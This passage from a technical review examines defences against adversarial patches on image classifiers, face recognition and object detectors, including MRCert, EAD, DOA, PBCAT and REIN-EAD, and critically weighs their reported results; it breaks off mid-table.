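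MRCert can certify some of these images. The clean original is one patch away from the attacked image, so if the defence returns the same label for the attacked image and every image one patch away from it, it would also give the original that label. Some of those images carry two patches, the attacker's and another one, so MRCert has to check combinations of up to four masks.

The extra masks make the condition harder to meet. With 16-pixel patches on ImageNet, MRCert certified 57.8% of clean images, compared with 63.5% for PatchCURE, a more efficient successor to PatchCleanser. With 32-pixel patches, MRCert certified 39.5% and PatchCURE 53.4%. Both methods had a clean accuracy of about 81%.

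Zhou and colleagues also attacked 500 images. Among those where the patch fooled the undefended network, MRCert returned the right label with a certificate for 35.1% with 16-pixel patches and 24.8% with 32-pixel patches, while PatchCURE certified none. Over all the patched images, PatchCURE gave the right label more often than MRCert, for 67.6% of images versus 62.4% with the smaller patch and 62.2% versus 49.0% with the larger. MRCert's certificates depend on the assumed patch size and on each incoming image carrying at most one patch.

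## Uniformly random patches as a stand-in for all patches

A covering mask hides the patch's pixels from the network, so the patch's content doesn't matter. A defence that leaves the patch visible has to work against any content the attacker chooses. Wu and colleagues train their defence, Embodied Active Defense (EAD), on patches whose pixel values are all random. They call this sample of possible contents the Uniform Superset Approximation for Adversarial Patches (USAP).

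EAD also moves its camera, so it sees the same scene from several angles. Its results could come from the random patches, the extra views or both, but most of the evidence points to the extra views.

### A camera that looks from several angles

The main test of EAD is face recognition, where the system decides whether two images show the same person. A network turns each face into a list of 512 numbers, and two faces match if their lists are similar enough. The attacker wears glasses with a patch on them.

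At each step t, EAD computes

{ŷ(t), b(t)} = f(o(t), b(t−1))

a(t) drawn from π(b(t))

s(t+1) = s(t) + a(t)

Here s(t) is the camera angle, made up of a horizontal and a vertical rotation, and o(t) is the image from that angle. The perception model f combines the new image with the belief b(t−1), a summary of the earlier views, and returns a prediction ŷ(t) and an updated belief. The policy π then sets how far to turn the camera. In face recognition, EAD takes four views.

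The camera can turn about 20° to either side and 14° up or down. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by much of the same team, explains that such limits stop the system from cheating by turning to an angle that hides the patch.

To train the policy by gradient descent, Wu and colleagues need to know how a small turn of the camera changes the image. They use EG3D, a generative model that renders a face from any angle and lets gradients pass through the rendering. They also use it to convert photographs from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, into 3D faces, so both training and testing take place in simulation.

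EAD's perception model first learns from randomly chosen views, then trains together with the policy. The underlying face-recognition network stays fixed throughout, so training on random patches can only affect how EAD combines the views and where it looks next, not how the network turns an image into numbers.

Wu and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited data and model capacity, the best policy always moves to the view that most reduces uncertainty about the answer. This explains why moving the camera could help, but it does not bound the damage an attacker's patch can do.

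### The surrogate set

Ideally, EAD would train on P(x), the set of all patches that fool the model in a scene x. Its objective is

min over θ, φ of E [ Σ over p ∈ P(x) of L(ŷ(t), y) ]

where θ and φ are the parameters of the perception model and the policy. Nobody can list P(x), and adversarial training would approximate it by running an attack at every training step. Wu and colleagues give two reasons for avoiding this inner attack. It takes a lot of computation, and a model trained on one kind of attack may not generalise to others.

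Memory is another obstacle for a system with a moving camera. An attack that computes gradients through all four views needs nearly 90 GB of GPU memory unless it recomputes intermediate results. Even without an inner attack, Wu and colleagues update the model after every second view to keep the calculation short.

They replace P(x) with a surrogate set of N random patches:

P̃ = {p₁, …, p_N}, with each pᵢ drawn from U(0, 1)^(H × W × C)

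H and W are the patch's height and width, and C is the number of colour channels. Each colour value is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, so the patches look like coloured static. The draws don't depend on the image, the model or any attack algorithm. In 40% of the training data, a patch covers 10% of the image.

Wu and colleagues write that N corresponds to the number of training epochs, or passes through the training data, and that P̃ contains all of P(x) as N goes to infinity. For face recognition, they trained for 100 epochs, 50 in each phase.

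The set of patches whose colour values all lie in [0, 1] contains every possible patch of the given size, and Chiang and colleagues bounded the loss over that whole set. USAP only measures the loss on patches sampled randomly from it.

### How much of the patch space the samples reach

If colour values can be any real number, the claim about infinite N is not strictly true, because even an infinite sequence of random draws has zero probability of matching a given patch exactly. The draws do come arbitrarily close to every patch, which for a continuous loss would be enough to make the worst loss over the draws equal to the worst loss over all patches. If colour values have only 256 levels, the set of patches is finite, and infinitely many draws would almost surely include every one.

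The claim is therefore reasonable as a statement about the limit, but any real training run is far from that limit. Wu and colleagues don't estimate how far. A simple calculation, which is not in their paper, gives a rough idea.

A 112×112 image has 12,544 pixels, so a patch covering 10% of it has about 1,254 pixels and 3,763 colour values. Take any particular patch whose values all lie between 0.1 and 0.9. A uniform draw lands within 0.1 of a given value with probability 0.2, so the probability that it does so for every value in the patch is

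0.2^3763 ≈ 10^−2630

With a billion draws, the chance that at least one comes this close is still only about 10^−2621.

An attack may not need every pixel to be right, so this test may be too strict. But random patches also miss most of the possible patches in much coarser ways. Consider the average of one colour channel over a 10×10 block. It is 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of

√(1/12) / √100 ≈ 0.029

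The average of a given block falls below 0.4 about once in 4,000 draws, and below 0.1 less than once in 10^57. Large dark or bright areas therefore almost never occur, although an attacker can easily paint them.

Random patches are also much weaker than optimised ones. Suppose a patch changes some score in the network linearly, and each of its 3,763 values has a weight of either w or −w. An attacker sets each value to 0 or 1, whichever does more harm, and moves the score by 0.5 × 3,763 × w ≈ 1,882w relative to a mid-grey patch. In a random patch, most of the effects cancel, and the standard deviation of the change is 0.289 × √3,763 × w ≈ 17.7w, about 106 times smaller than the attacker's change. The chance that a random patch gets even halfway to the attacker's result is below 10^−204. Real networks are not linear, but gradient attacks succeed by coordinating pixels in the same kind of way.

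Some random patches fool a face-recognition network, since anything placed over the eyes hides useful features. P̃ therefore probably contains some members of P(x), but mostly mild ones. Because training adds up the losses, a rare harmful patch would have little influence.

Sampling from a mixture that included flat colours and smooth shapes would cover more of the coarse patterns. It would still miss nearly all of the detailed ones, because the number of dimensions stays the same.

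### Random patches in an ordinary classifier

Training on random patches could still help a model resist optimised ones, for example by teaching it to ignore the covered region whatever it contains. The calculation can't rule this out, so an experiment is needed to test it.

Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, ran an experiment without a moving camera. They trained ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, on images with random-valued patches in random places, and compared it with networks trained on clean images or on images with optimised patches. The patches were 8×8 pixels, or 6.25% of the image, and stayed out of the central 10×10 pixels so that they would not hide the main object.

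To attack each image, Rao and colleagues ran 100 gradient steps from each of 30 random starting points and 1,000 steps from each of three more. They counted the image as an error if any of the 33 runs succeeded. The strongest attack also moved the patch in two-pixel steps towards places where the loss was higher. The table shows the share of test images that each network misclassified on CIFAR-10 and on a set of German traffic signs.

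| Dataset | Patches used in training | No patch | Attack at a fixed place | Attack at a random place | Attack at an optimised place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 9.7% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 9.1% | 94.5% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Optimised | 8.8% | 27.9% | 39.6% | 45.1% |
| Traffic signs | None | 2.7% | 12.5% | 95.4% | 98.8% |
| Traffic signs | Random | 2.0% | 6.7% | 69.2% | 79.9% |
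| Traffic signs | Optimised | 2.7% | 3.3% | 7.4% | 10.6% |

Training with random patches didn't reduce clean accuracy on either dataset, but it gave almost no protection on CIFAR-10. It helped somewhat on traffic signs, though the strongest attack still caused errors on about 80% of images.

The random-patch network looked much better against weaker attacks. On CIFAR-10, with patches at random places and three starting points, a 10-step attack caused errors on 54.7% of images, compared with 96.9% for the network trained without patches. The random-patch network's error rate rose to 93.8% with 100 steps and 97.5% with 1,000. Training on random patches had made harmful patches slower to find but had not removed them, so a 10-step evaluation would have overstated the network's robustness.

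These results apply to EAD only by analogy, because Rao and colleagues trained a whole classifier on single images, while EAD combines several views from a fixed network. Still, the results show that any protection EAD gets from random patches would have to come from how it uses those views.

### EAD on faces

Wu and colleagues measured clean accuracy on 2,000 pairs of faces. EAD was right on 90.45% of them, and the undefended network on 88.86%. They tested robustness on 100 pairs, with patches covering 8% of the image. The attacker tried either to match someone else's face (impersonation) or to avoid matching their own (dodging).

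The table gives success rates for four existing attacks and one adaptive attack. MIM and EoT optimise pixel values directly, and EoT averages over changes such as rotation and lighting. GenAP and 3DAdv search among the outputs of a generative model, so their patches tend to have smooth, face-like textures. 3DAdv also averages over camera angles, which makes its patches work from different viewpoints. The adaptive attack, in the last row, builds on 3DAdv and accounts for the moving camera.

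| Attack | Impersonation, undefended | Impersonation, EAD | Dodging, undefended | Dodging, EAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIM | 100.0% | 4.1% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| EoT | 100.0% | 3.1% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| GenAP | 99.0% | 5.1% | 99.0% | 2.1% |
| 3DAdv | 89.0% | 7.2% | 98.0% | 13.7% |
| Adaptive | 100.0% | 8.3% | 100.0% | 22.1% |

In the abstract, Wu and colleagues say that EAD reduces the average success rate of unseen attacks by 95%. That agrees with the first four rows, but the reduction for dodging is smaller against the adaptive attack, at about 78%.

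The sample is small. The adaptive figures correspond to about 8 successes in 96 attempts for impersonation and 21 in 95 for dodging. Sampling error alone gives 95% confidence intervals of roughly 4% to 16% and 15% to 31%.

Larger patches weaken the defence, especially against dodging. When 3DAdv patches grew from 10% of the image, the size used in training, to 12%, the success rate for dodging rose from 16.8% to 34.8%, while the rate for impersonation rose only from 8.3% to 10.4%. Wu and colleagues describe the success rate as notably low even for larger patches, which fits the impersonation results better than the dodging results.

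EAD also helped in object detection, though by less. Wu and colleagues tested it on 360 scenes from a driving simulator, where patches on billboards made the detector miss vehicles. They used mean average precision, which measures how well a detector identifies and locates objects on a scale from 0 to 100. When there were no patches, the detector scored 46.6 whether or not it used EAD. Three attacks lowered the score to between 30.6 and 34.2 without EAD and to about 39.4 with it, so EAD prevented roughly half of the loss.

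### Attacks on the moving camera

An attacker who knows about EAD has to fool it from several angles, and the angles themselves depend on the patch. Wu and colleagues tried four ways of doing this:

- The first attack pretends that the camera moves at random within its limits, and optimises the patch for the average of these movements.
- The second targets the perception model, pushing its belief as far as possible from what it would be without a patch.
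- The third tries to make the policy keep the camera still, so that EAD never gets a better view.
- The fourth follows the true gradient through the whole four-step process, and recomputes intermediate results to save memory.

| Attack | Impersonation | Dodging |
|---|---|---|
| Random camera movements | 8.33% | 22.11% |
| Perception model | 1.04% | 10.11% |
| Policy | 9.38% | 16.84% |
| Whole process | 7.29% | 15.79% |

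This evaluation is more careful than many defences get, and the low success rates are evidence that EAD is hard to attack. But the figures in the last row are suspicious, because the attack on the whole process does worse than the first attack on both tasks, even though it uses the camera's actual movements and the first attack only guesses at them. Wu and colleagues suggest that the gradients vanish or explode over the four steps. If so, the attack on the whole process didn't find the best patch it could have, and an attacker with a better optimiser might exceed 22%.

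The table also lists each attack separately. An attacker could run all four and wear whichever patch worked. The combined success rate is at least 9.38% for impersonation and 22.11% for dodging, and it is higher if different attacks succeed on different faces. Rao and colleagues counted errors in this stricter way.

Yang and colleagues later tested EAD against attackers who cannot see inside the model. Patches made on other face-recognition networks succeeded in 4% to 7% of attempts. Attacks that used only the model's outputs succeeded in 4.1% of impersonation attempts and about 1% or fewer of dodging attempts. If the white-box attacks had failed only because EAD's gradients were misleading, these output-based attacks might have done better. Their low success rates make that explanation less likely, but they don't show that the strongest white-box attack has been found.

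### How much the random patches contribute

Wu and colleagues also measured what each part of EAD adds by introducing the parts one at a time. The table shows clean accuracy and the success rates of impersonation attacks at each step. The second row uses the ordinary face-recognition network with several randomly chosen views. The next two rows use the perception model trained without patches, first with random movements and then with the learned policy. The last row is the full defence.

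| Version | Clean accuracy | GenAP | 3DAdv | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, single view | 88.86% | 99.00% | 98.00% | 98.00% |
| Several random views | 90.38% | 8.33% | 76.77% | 76.77% |
| Perception model | 90.22% | 22.19% | 30.77% | 31.13% |
| With learned policy | 89.85% | 7.23% | 11.34% | 15.63% |
| With random patches | 90.45% | 5.15% | 7.21% | 8.33% |

The success rate of adaptive impersonation fell from 98% to 15.63% before EAD had trained on any patches. Training on random patches lowered it further, to 8.33%. The random patches therefore account for about 7 of the 90 percentage points in the defence's total reduction.

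The last step is larger relative to the version just before it, nearly halving the remaining success rate, but that is only seven fewer successful attacks among about 96 face pairs. The change against 3DAdv is about four pairs, and MIM's success rate rose slightly after the addition, from 3.09% to 4.12%. These results are compatible with a modest benefit from random patches, or with a smaller one plus some luck. Wu and colleagues report this breakdown only for impersonation, so it doesn't show how much the patches help against dodging, where EAD is weakest.

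Random camera movements alone reduced GenAP's success rate from 99% to 8.33%, because its patches do not account for changes in viewpoint. EAD's good result against GenAP is therefore not evidence that training on static prepares a model for face-like patches.

The gain in clean accuracy also comes mainly from the extra views. The ordinary network reached 90.38% with several random views, almost the same as the full defence. Random patches did not reduce clean accuracy here or for Rao and colleagues. Interval bounds, which do cover every patch, reduce it considerably. Random patches preserve clean accuracy partly because training on them requires so little robustness.

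### Patch finders trained on noise

The same paper also compares random and optimised training patches more directly. Two of the rival defences, Segment and Complete (SAC) and PatchZero, use a network called a segmenter to mark a patch's pixels, then blank them out. Wu and colleagues trained one version of the segmenter on noise and another on patches from the EoT attack. They call the noise Gaussian in the main text and USAP in the appendix, but both are static with no larger structure.

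The table gives success rates for impersonation with patches covering 8% of the image. The last column comes from Yang and colleagues, who took the worst result from a series of adaptive attacks.

| Defence | Training patches | Clean accuracy | MIM | GenAP | 3DAdv | Worst adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | Noise | 86.83% | 6.1% | 67.7% | 64.6% | 67.7% |
| SAC | EoT | 80.55% | 3.2% | 18.9% | 22.1% | 51.7% |
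| PatchZero | Noise | 87.58% | 4.2% | 59.4% | 45.8% | 92.9% |
| PatchZero | EoT | 85.85% | 3.1% | 19.1% | 27.4% | 99.0% |

The segmenters trained on noise did well against MIM, which sets each pixel separately and tends to produce noisy patches, but far worse against GenAP and 3DAdv. This would be expected from the block averages, since training only on noise doesn't teach a segmenter to recognise a smooth, face-like patch as foreign.

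Training on EoT patches reduced GenAP's success rate by about 40 to 50 points, although the segmenters had never seen GenAP patches. Wu and colleagues avoided attack-generated patches because they feared overfitting to one kind of attack. In this case, training on patches from one attack generalised to another much better than training on noise did.

Training on optimised patches lowered SAC's clean accuracy by six points and PatchZero's by nearly two. For dodging, EoT training lowered the success rate of GenAP from 58.4% to 14.3% against PatchZero, but only from 92.8% to 79.6% against SAC, and 3DAdv became more successful. SAC extends each marked region into a larger square, and Wu and colleagues found that the version trained on EoT patches more often covered the eyes and nose, which helps a dodging attacker by making the person harder to recognise.

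When attackers took the defence into account (last column), training on optimised patches helped SAC a little and did not help PatchZero. It made the segmenters better at finding patches from attacks that ignored the defence, but neither kind of training made these defences secure.

### Noise and unfamiliar patches in detection

Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, studied the simpler task of deciding whether an image contains a patch. They added ten ready-made patches to photographs, trained each detector on one patch, and tested it on the other nine. Each detector passes features from an existing vision network to a simple classifier.

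Detectors did very well on the patch they had trained on and often poorly on others. One detector using the convolutional network VGG16 recognised its own training patch with 99% accuracy, but averaged 59% on the other nine. Detectors using a vision transformer generalised better, averaging between 73% and 86% on the same dataset, depending on the training patch. A single patch is not a good substitute for all patches, even when the defender only needs to detect that one is present.

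Kumar and Agarwal then tested whether adding random noise during training would help. For their best training patch, they report that accuracy on unfamiliar patches fell from 85.26% to 79.81%, and conclude that noise does not improve robustness. This noise resembles camera noise and affects the whole image, so it differs from a patch of random pixels.

The drop may have little to do with the training. The lower figure comes from test images that also contained unfamiliar noise, and a detector trained without noise had already scored about 80% under those conditions, so training with noise may have made no difference. This is still a useful negative result, because it gives no sign that random variation in training teaches a detector what unfamiliar patches look like. But it is weak evidence about USAP, where the model has to identify a face and can move to get a better view.

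### What random patches save

Random patches take very little compute to generate. Wu and colleagues estimate that training EAD takes 175 GPU-hours, compared with 104 for SAC and PatchZero and 376 for DOA, an adversarial-training defence. Most of EAD's compute goes into rendering faces from new angles. In their own run, the first phase used two A100 GPUs for 210 minutes, and the second used eight for 867 minutes, about 94% of the total GPU time.

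An inner attack would have required much more compute, since a ten-step attack needs ten extra passes through the rendered views for every batch with patches, on top of the memory problem. Leaving it out was a sensible choice for a defence of this kind, and random patches gave a modest improvement for almost no extra compute.

In their version of the defence, Yang and colleagues nevertheless replaced random patches with patches from a gradient attack that they ran once before training. They write that USAP needs extensive sampling to include enough adversarial examples, and present the change mainly as a way to sample more efficiently. But for patches with thousands of colour values, no practical amount of uniform sampling would come close to most of the patches an attacker could make.

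## Patches generated by gradient attacks, during training and before it

Random patches almost never resemble the ones an attacker would make, so a defender who wants harmful training examples has to search for them. If the search runs during training, each new patch targets the model's current weaknesses. Searching once before training takes far less computation, but the patches then stay the same while the model changes. Either way, the model trains only on the patches the search found, which stand in for the full set of possible patches. A low loss on these patches doesn't guarantee a low loss on others, so these defences have to be judged by how well they do against attacks they weren't trained on.

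### Rectangles in the most harmful place

*Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) starts from three physical attacks: printed eyeglass frames that fool face recognition, stickers on stop signs, and the patch of Brown and colleagues. The three look different, but each covers a small part of the image. The paper's defence, Defense against Occlusion Attacks (DOA), therefore trains on one generic attack, a rectangle of fixed size that can go anywhere in the image and have any content.

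Running PGD at every possible position would take too long, so DOA chooses a position before optimising the patch's content. It slides a plain grey rectangle across the image, keeps the position with the highest loss, and runs PGD inside the rectangle there. A 100×50 rectangle that moves five pixels at a time has 875 positions on a 224×224 photograph of a face. A faster version computes the gradient of the loss once, adds up the squared gradients inside each candidate rectangle, and tries the grey rectangle only at the 30 positions with the largest sums. Both versions assume that an optimised patch will also be damaging where the grey rectangle gives the highest loss, which is plausible but not guaranteed.

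On 40 images of stop signs, a sticker attack with 1,000 steps reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 25%. Adversarial training on faint changes to the whole image raised accuracy under this attack to 42.5%. DOA raised it to 90.5% with the full search and 84% with the faster one, even though it trained on a single 7×7 square and the stickers were groups of small rectangles. DOA lowered clean accuracy over 16 types of sign from 98.7% to 92.5% with the full search and to 95.8% with the faster one.

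For faces, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik trained on rectangles covering about 10% of the image and tested square patches of several sizes. The table shows accuracy by the share of the image the test patch covered.

| Network | No patch | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 99.3% | 80.7% | 41.2% | 19.4% | 9.8% | 5.8% |
| DOA, 100×50 rectangle | 99.3% | 98.7% | 97.8% | 97.2% | 81.2% | 24.2% |
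| DOA, 70×70 rectangle | 99.4% | 98.4% | 97.3% | 96.5% | 63.2% | 44.1% |

The protection extends somewhat past the training size and then drops quickly. These patches were also weaker than they could have been, because the attack made one patch from 27 photographs and used it on every image, whereas a real attacker could optimise a patch for a particular photograph. The task was also easy, since the network only had to tell ten people apart.

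### DOA as a baseline

DOA did much worse on faces when Yang and colleagues used it as a baseline for REIN-EAD, their defence with a moving camera. Impersonation attacks with access to the model's internals succeeded in 90% to 97% of attempts, and those without access succeeded in 16% to 35%. DOA's clean accuracy was 79.55%, compared with 88.86% for the undefended network. Their task was harder because the network had to compare pairs of faces instead of choosing among ten known people.

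The baseline may also have trained on weak patches. In the main text, Yang and colleagues write that they used ten PGD steps of 2/255, which can move a pixel by at most 20 of the 256 levels from its starting value. Their MIM and EoT attacks on the finished network used 150 steps of 1.5/255, enough to move a pixel by 225 levels. In an appendix, they instead write that they kept DOA's default settings apart from the patch size. The original face experiments used 30 steps of 8 levels or 50 steps of 4. If the main text is right, the failure on faces is not a fair test of DOA.

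On 3D objects, three white-box attacks, in which the attacker can see inside the model, succeeded only about 7% of the time against the same baseline, while an adaptive attack succeeded 59.75% of the time. This gap is odd because a DOA network is an ordinary classifier with different weights, so any attack that uses those weights already takes the defence into account. Patches made on a different network succeeded 5.57% of the time, nearly as often as the white-box patches, so the white-box patches were probably not optimised well against the DOA network. The 59.75% figure is the better guide to its robustness.

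### PBCAT

An object detector has to find every object in a scene, and each object could carry a patch, so DOA's search would have to run separately for each one. With five objects, 30 candidate positions and 30 PGD steps, one training step would take 5 × (30 + 30) = 300 passes through the network.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, reduced this to one pass. They also wanted to cover adversarial clothing, whose pattern extends over most of the body. Their method, patch-based composite adversarial training, adds two perturbations to each training image: strong patches on some of the objects and faint noise over the whole image. Each training step works as follows:

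1. Give each object a 50% chance of carrying a square patch, centred at a random point near the middle of its bounding box. If the patch were always in the same place, the detector could learn to work out the box from the patch.
2. Run the detector forwards and backwards once. The backward pass gives the gradient for the weights, which updates the detector, and the gradient g for the pixels.
3. Use g to update the patch and the noise.
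4. Divide each square into 64 cells, rank them by the average size of the gradient, and keep the top 32. The mask M is 1 in these cells and 0 elsewhere.

In units of the 256-level scale, the updates are

patch ← clip(patch + 8 · sign(g), −64, 64)

noise ← clip(noise + 4 · sign(g), −4, 4)

total change = M ⊙ patch + noise

where clip keeps each value within the limits that follow it. The method uses each batch of images eight times in a row, so the perturbations can build up over several updates while the detector keeps learning. This technique, known as free adversarial training, comes from earlier work by Shafahi and co-workers.

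The side of each square is about 0.28 times the diagonal of the object's box. For a square box, the patch covers 16% of the area, or 8% after the method drops half of the patch's cells.

This training set is far from a superset of the threat. A real sticker can change a pixel by up to 255 levels, but the training patches can change it by at most 64, or 68 with the noise. The set also contains no clothing patterns, so any robustness to them has to come from generalisation.

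### Results on unseen attacks

Li and colleagues trained the detector Faster R-CNN on MS-COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and tested how well it found people under three attacks. AdvPatch is a square patch on the person, AdvTexture is clothing with a repeating adversarial pattern, and AdvCaT is clothing that looks like ordinary camouflage. Li and colleagues optimised all three attacks with full knowledge of each defence.

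The table gives average precision from 0 to 100, counting a detection as correct if its box overlaps the true one by at least half. The patch results use real photographs, and the clothing results use rendered people. SAC and Jedi find and remove patches. AdvOD, by some of the same researchers, trains only on faint noise over the whole image.

| Defence | Clean, photographs | AdvPatch | Clean, rendered | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
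|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 86.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| SAC | 96.2 | 57.1 | 85.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Jedi | 92.3 | 64.4 | 88.1 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| AdvOD | 95.9 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 92.5 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

The defences that remove patches had almost no effect against adversarial clothing. AdvOD did much better, although it was trained on neither patches nor clothing, and PBCAT improved on AdvOD by 29.7 points against AdvTexture.

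Clean accuracy fell by 0.8 points on photographs, a slight loss that Li and colleagues acknowledge. It rose by about six points on rendered people, but AdvOD gained just as much, so the gain probably comes from the training recipe that the two methods share. Both start from a network already adversarially trained on ImageNet. Training took 44 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 34 for AdvOD.

Li and colleagues also trained versions with parts of the method missing. The AdvOD row in the table below comes from the main comparison.

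| Training perturbations | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Whole-image noise only (AdvOD) | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Noise and square patches | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Noise and a random half of the cells | 59.0 | 14.2 | 47.0 |
| Noise and the highest-gradient half | 77.6 | 63.3 | 56.4 |

Training on square patches alone gave no protection, even against AdvPatch, where the undefended detector scored 37.3. Adding square patches to the noise helped against AdvPatch but seems to have weakened the defense against clothing. Only the version that chose cells by gradient did well against all three attacks.

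Li and colleagues present the noise as a way to cover the whole image without hiding the objects. They had first tried larger patches, but doubling the side of the patch in a version with 16 cells lowered the score from 78.3 to 63.4 against AdvPatch and from 50.8 to 24.6 against AdvTexture. They suspect that large patches destroy too much of the object for the detector to learn. If so, enlarging the training set helps only while its images still show the objects the model should recognise.

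Some of PBCAT's results are inconsistent. The full method scored 60.2 against AdvTexture in the main comparison and 63.3 in the ablation study, though its other two scores are the same in both. Treating every pixel as its own cell lowered the AdvTexture score to 20.4 but raised the AdvCaT score to 59.4. The choice of detector also mattered. With DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, PBCAT scored 56.8 against AdvCaT but only 16.8 against AdvTexture. PBCAT does generalise to unseen attacks, but how well it will work against a particular one is hard to predict.

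Li and colleagues also ran both detectors on four videos of people in real adversarial clothing. The undefended detector often missed the wearers, while the one trained with PBCAT found them in most frames. This test is easier than the rendered one because the clothing came from the earlier attack papers and was not designed to fool the PBCAT-trained detector.

### Patches made once, before training

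PBCAT needs almost no extra passes because its attack shares the detector's backward pass. A defence with a moving camera can't save passes this way, because an attack during training would have to account for every view in the sequence. Yang and colleagues therefore run the attack before training, a method they call Offline Adversarial Patch Approximation (OAPA).

OAPA takes the visual backbone, the pretrained network that turns each image into features, and runs projected gradient ascent on patches to raise its loss. In the notation used for PGD earlier, each patch follows

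p ← Π [ p + α · sign(∇L(backbone with p in view)) ]

where the gradient is taken over the patch's pixels and Π keeps them between 0 and 1. The finished patches form the surrogate set, and the rest of the system trains on them without running another attack. The backbone stays frozen throughout, so patches that fool it at the start still fool it at the end. The parts that do learn are the model that combines the views and the policy that moves the camera. OAPA never searches for weaknesses in those.

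The set has the same form as the one in USAP, the uniformly random patches of the original EAD, but its patches come from a gradient attack run before training. Yang and colleagues stopped sampling uniformly because it takes a great many draws to collect enough patches that fool the model. As with EAD, they also wanted to avoid running an attack inside the training loop. Running the attack beforehand saves computing time, but the method still depends on an assumption about the attacker because somebody has to choose which attack to run.

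### What else changed in REIN-EAD

Besides its training patches, REIN-EAD differs from EAD in how it plans and learns its movements. EAD's policy chose each movement to reduce uncertainty at the next step, and it often returned to views it had already seen. REIN-EAD plans over a longer sequence, with 16 steps on faces instead of four. It uses reinforcement learning, trying movements and receiving a reward, so it does not need a simulator that gradients can pass through.

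The reward at step t is the drop in the prediction loss:

r(t) = L(t−1) − γ L(t)

Here γ is a discount factor, usually just below 1. Suppose γ is 1 and the loss goes from 2.0 to 1.2 and then to 0.5. The rewards are 0.8 and 0.7, which sum to 1.5, the total drop in loss. The policy gets feedback after every movement, but maximising the total reward still minimises the final loss.

In face recognition, the strongest adaptive attack succeeded against REIN-EAD in 7.37% of impersonation attempts and 14.43% of dodging attempts, compared with 9.38% and 22.11% for EAD. REIN-EAD's clean accuracy was 89.03%, slightly below EAD's 90.45%.

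However, REIN-EAD was tested against fewer adaptive attacks than EAD, because Yang and colleagues could not extend the attack on EAD's whole four-step process to REIN-EAD's 16 steps. Some of the apparent improvement may come from REIN-EAD being harder to evaluate.

### How much the offline patches contribute

To measure the effect of OAPA, Yang and colleagues compared REIN-EAD without it, with patches from a single gradient step, and with patches from full PGD. The table gives clean accuracy and impersonation attack success rates, averaged over five runs.

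| Version | Clean accuracy | MIM | EoT | GenAP | 3DAdv | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without OAPA | 89.02% | 2.12% | 3.19% | 5.33% | 12.77% | 6.38% |
| One-step patches | 88.95% | 3.22% | 3.03% | 5.15% | 13.18% | 5.14% |
| PGD patches | 89.03% | 2.10% | 1.06% | 3.15% | 7.37% | 4.21% |

Better-optimised patches gave better results, and clean accuracy stayed near 89%, but the effects are small. The drop in the adaptive attack's success rate from 6.38% to 4.21% is about two face pairs out of roughly 95. The largest gain, against 3DAdv, is about five pairs. For the adaptive attack, the standard deviations over the five runs are below one percentage point, but they mostly reflect randomness in the camera's movements, not how much the result would change with other faces.

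Like EAD, REIN-EAD had most of its protection before training patches were added. Without OAPA, it reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks from 98% to 6.38%, so any set of training patches could lower that rate by at most another 6.38 percentage points.

The main experiments do not compare the same model trained on OAPA patches and on uniformly random ones. The closest comparison is between EAD with random patches, at 8.33% adaptive success, and REIN-EAD with PGD patches, at 4.21%, but those systems also differ in policy, number of views and training algorithm. These other differences could explain much of the gap, since REIN-EAD without OAPA already does better than EAD with random patches. PGD patches are probably the better training set, because random ones are rarely harmful, but these experiments do not establish it.

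### Objects that the camera can circle

The 3D object experiments use scans of real objects, with a patch that covers 20% of the object's bounding box as seen from the front. White-box attacks that ignored the moving camera succeeded against REIN-EAD in 3% to 4% of attempts. The adaptive attack succeeded in 28.96%, the lowest rate among the defences compared. The rate for DIFFender, which uses a generative model to remove patches, was 45.08%. REIN-EAD's clean accuracy was 88.93%, slightly higher than the undefended classifier's 88.17%.

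An attacker who knows the defence can therefore still fool it more than a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues write in their introduction that REIN-EAD reduces attack success by 95% across a range of tasks, but the reduction is about 71% against the adaptive attack on objects.

The camera also has far more freedom here than with faces. It can turn up to 90° to either side and rise until it is directly overhead, and a patch on the front of the object is barely visible from many of those positions. Yang and colleagues limited the camera in the face experiments to prevent this. The object results may therefore depend partly on finding a view without the patch, which is sensible for a robot but is weak evidence of how well the model copes with a patch it can see.

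### Is the set "adversary-agnostic"?

OAPA's procedure uses one attack strategy, projected gradient ascent, against one backbone. It fixes the patch size at 10% of the image for faces and 20% of the bounding box for objects. Yang and colleagues nevertheless call OAPA "adversary-agnostic", write that it needs no specific assumptions about what the attacker can do, and describe it as capturing patterns from diverse attack strategies.

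Their baselines suggest a stricter meaning. They trained the patch finders in SAC and PatchZero on Gaussian noise to keep those defences adversary-agnostic, and labelled the versions trained on EoT patches "adversarial training". If training on EoT patches makes a defence depend on an attack, so does training on PGD patches.

Several of the test attacks also closely resemble PGD. MIM is PGD with momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, and EoT follows an averaged gradient. Low success rates for these attacks show that the defence generalises within the family of attacks it was trained on. GenAP and 3DAdv also follow gradients, but their smooth, face-like patches look quite different from PGD's.

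The best reply is that the attacks least like the training patches, those that used only the model's outputs, succeeded in about 1% to 2% of impersonation attempts. Yang and colleagues also used AdvCaT's camouflage patterns to try to hide cars from a detector in the driving simulator CARLA. The table shows average precision, averaged over stricter overlap thresholds than in the PBCAT tests.

| Defence | Clean | EoT | AdvCaT |
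|---|---|---|---|
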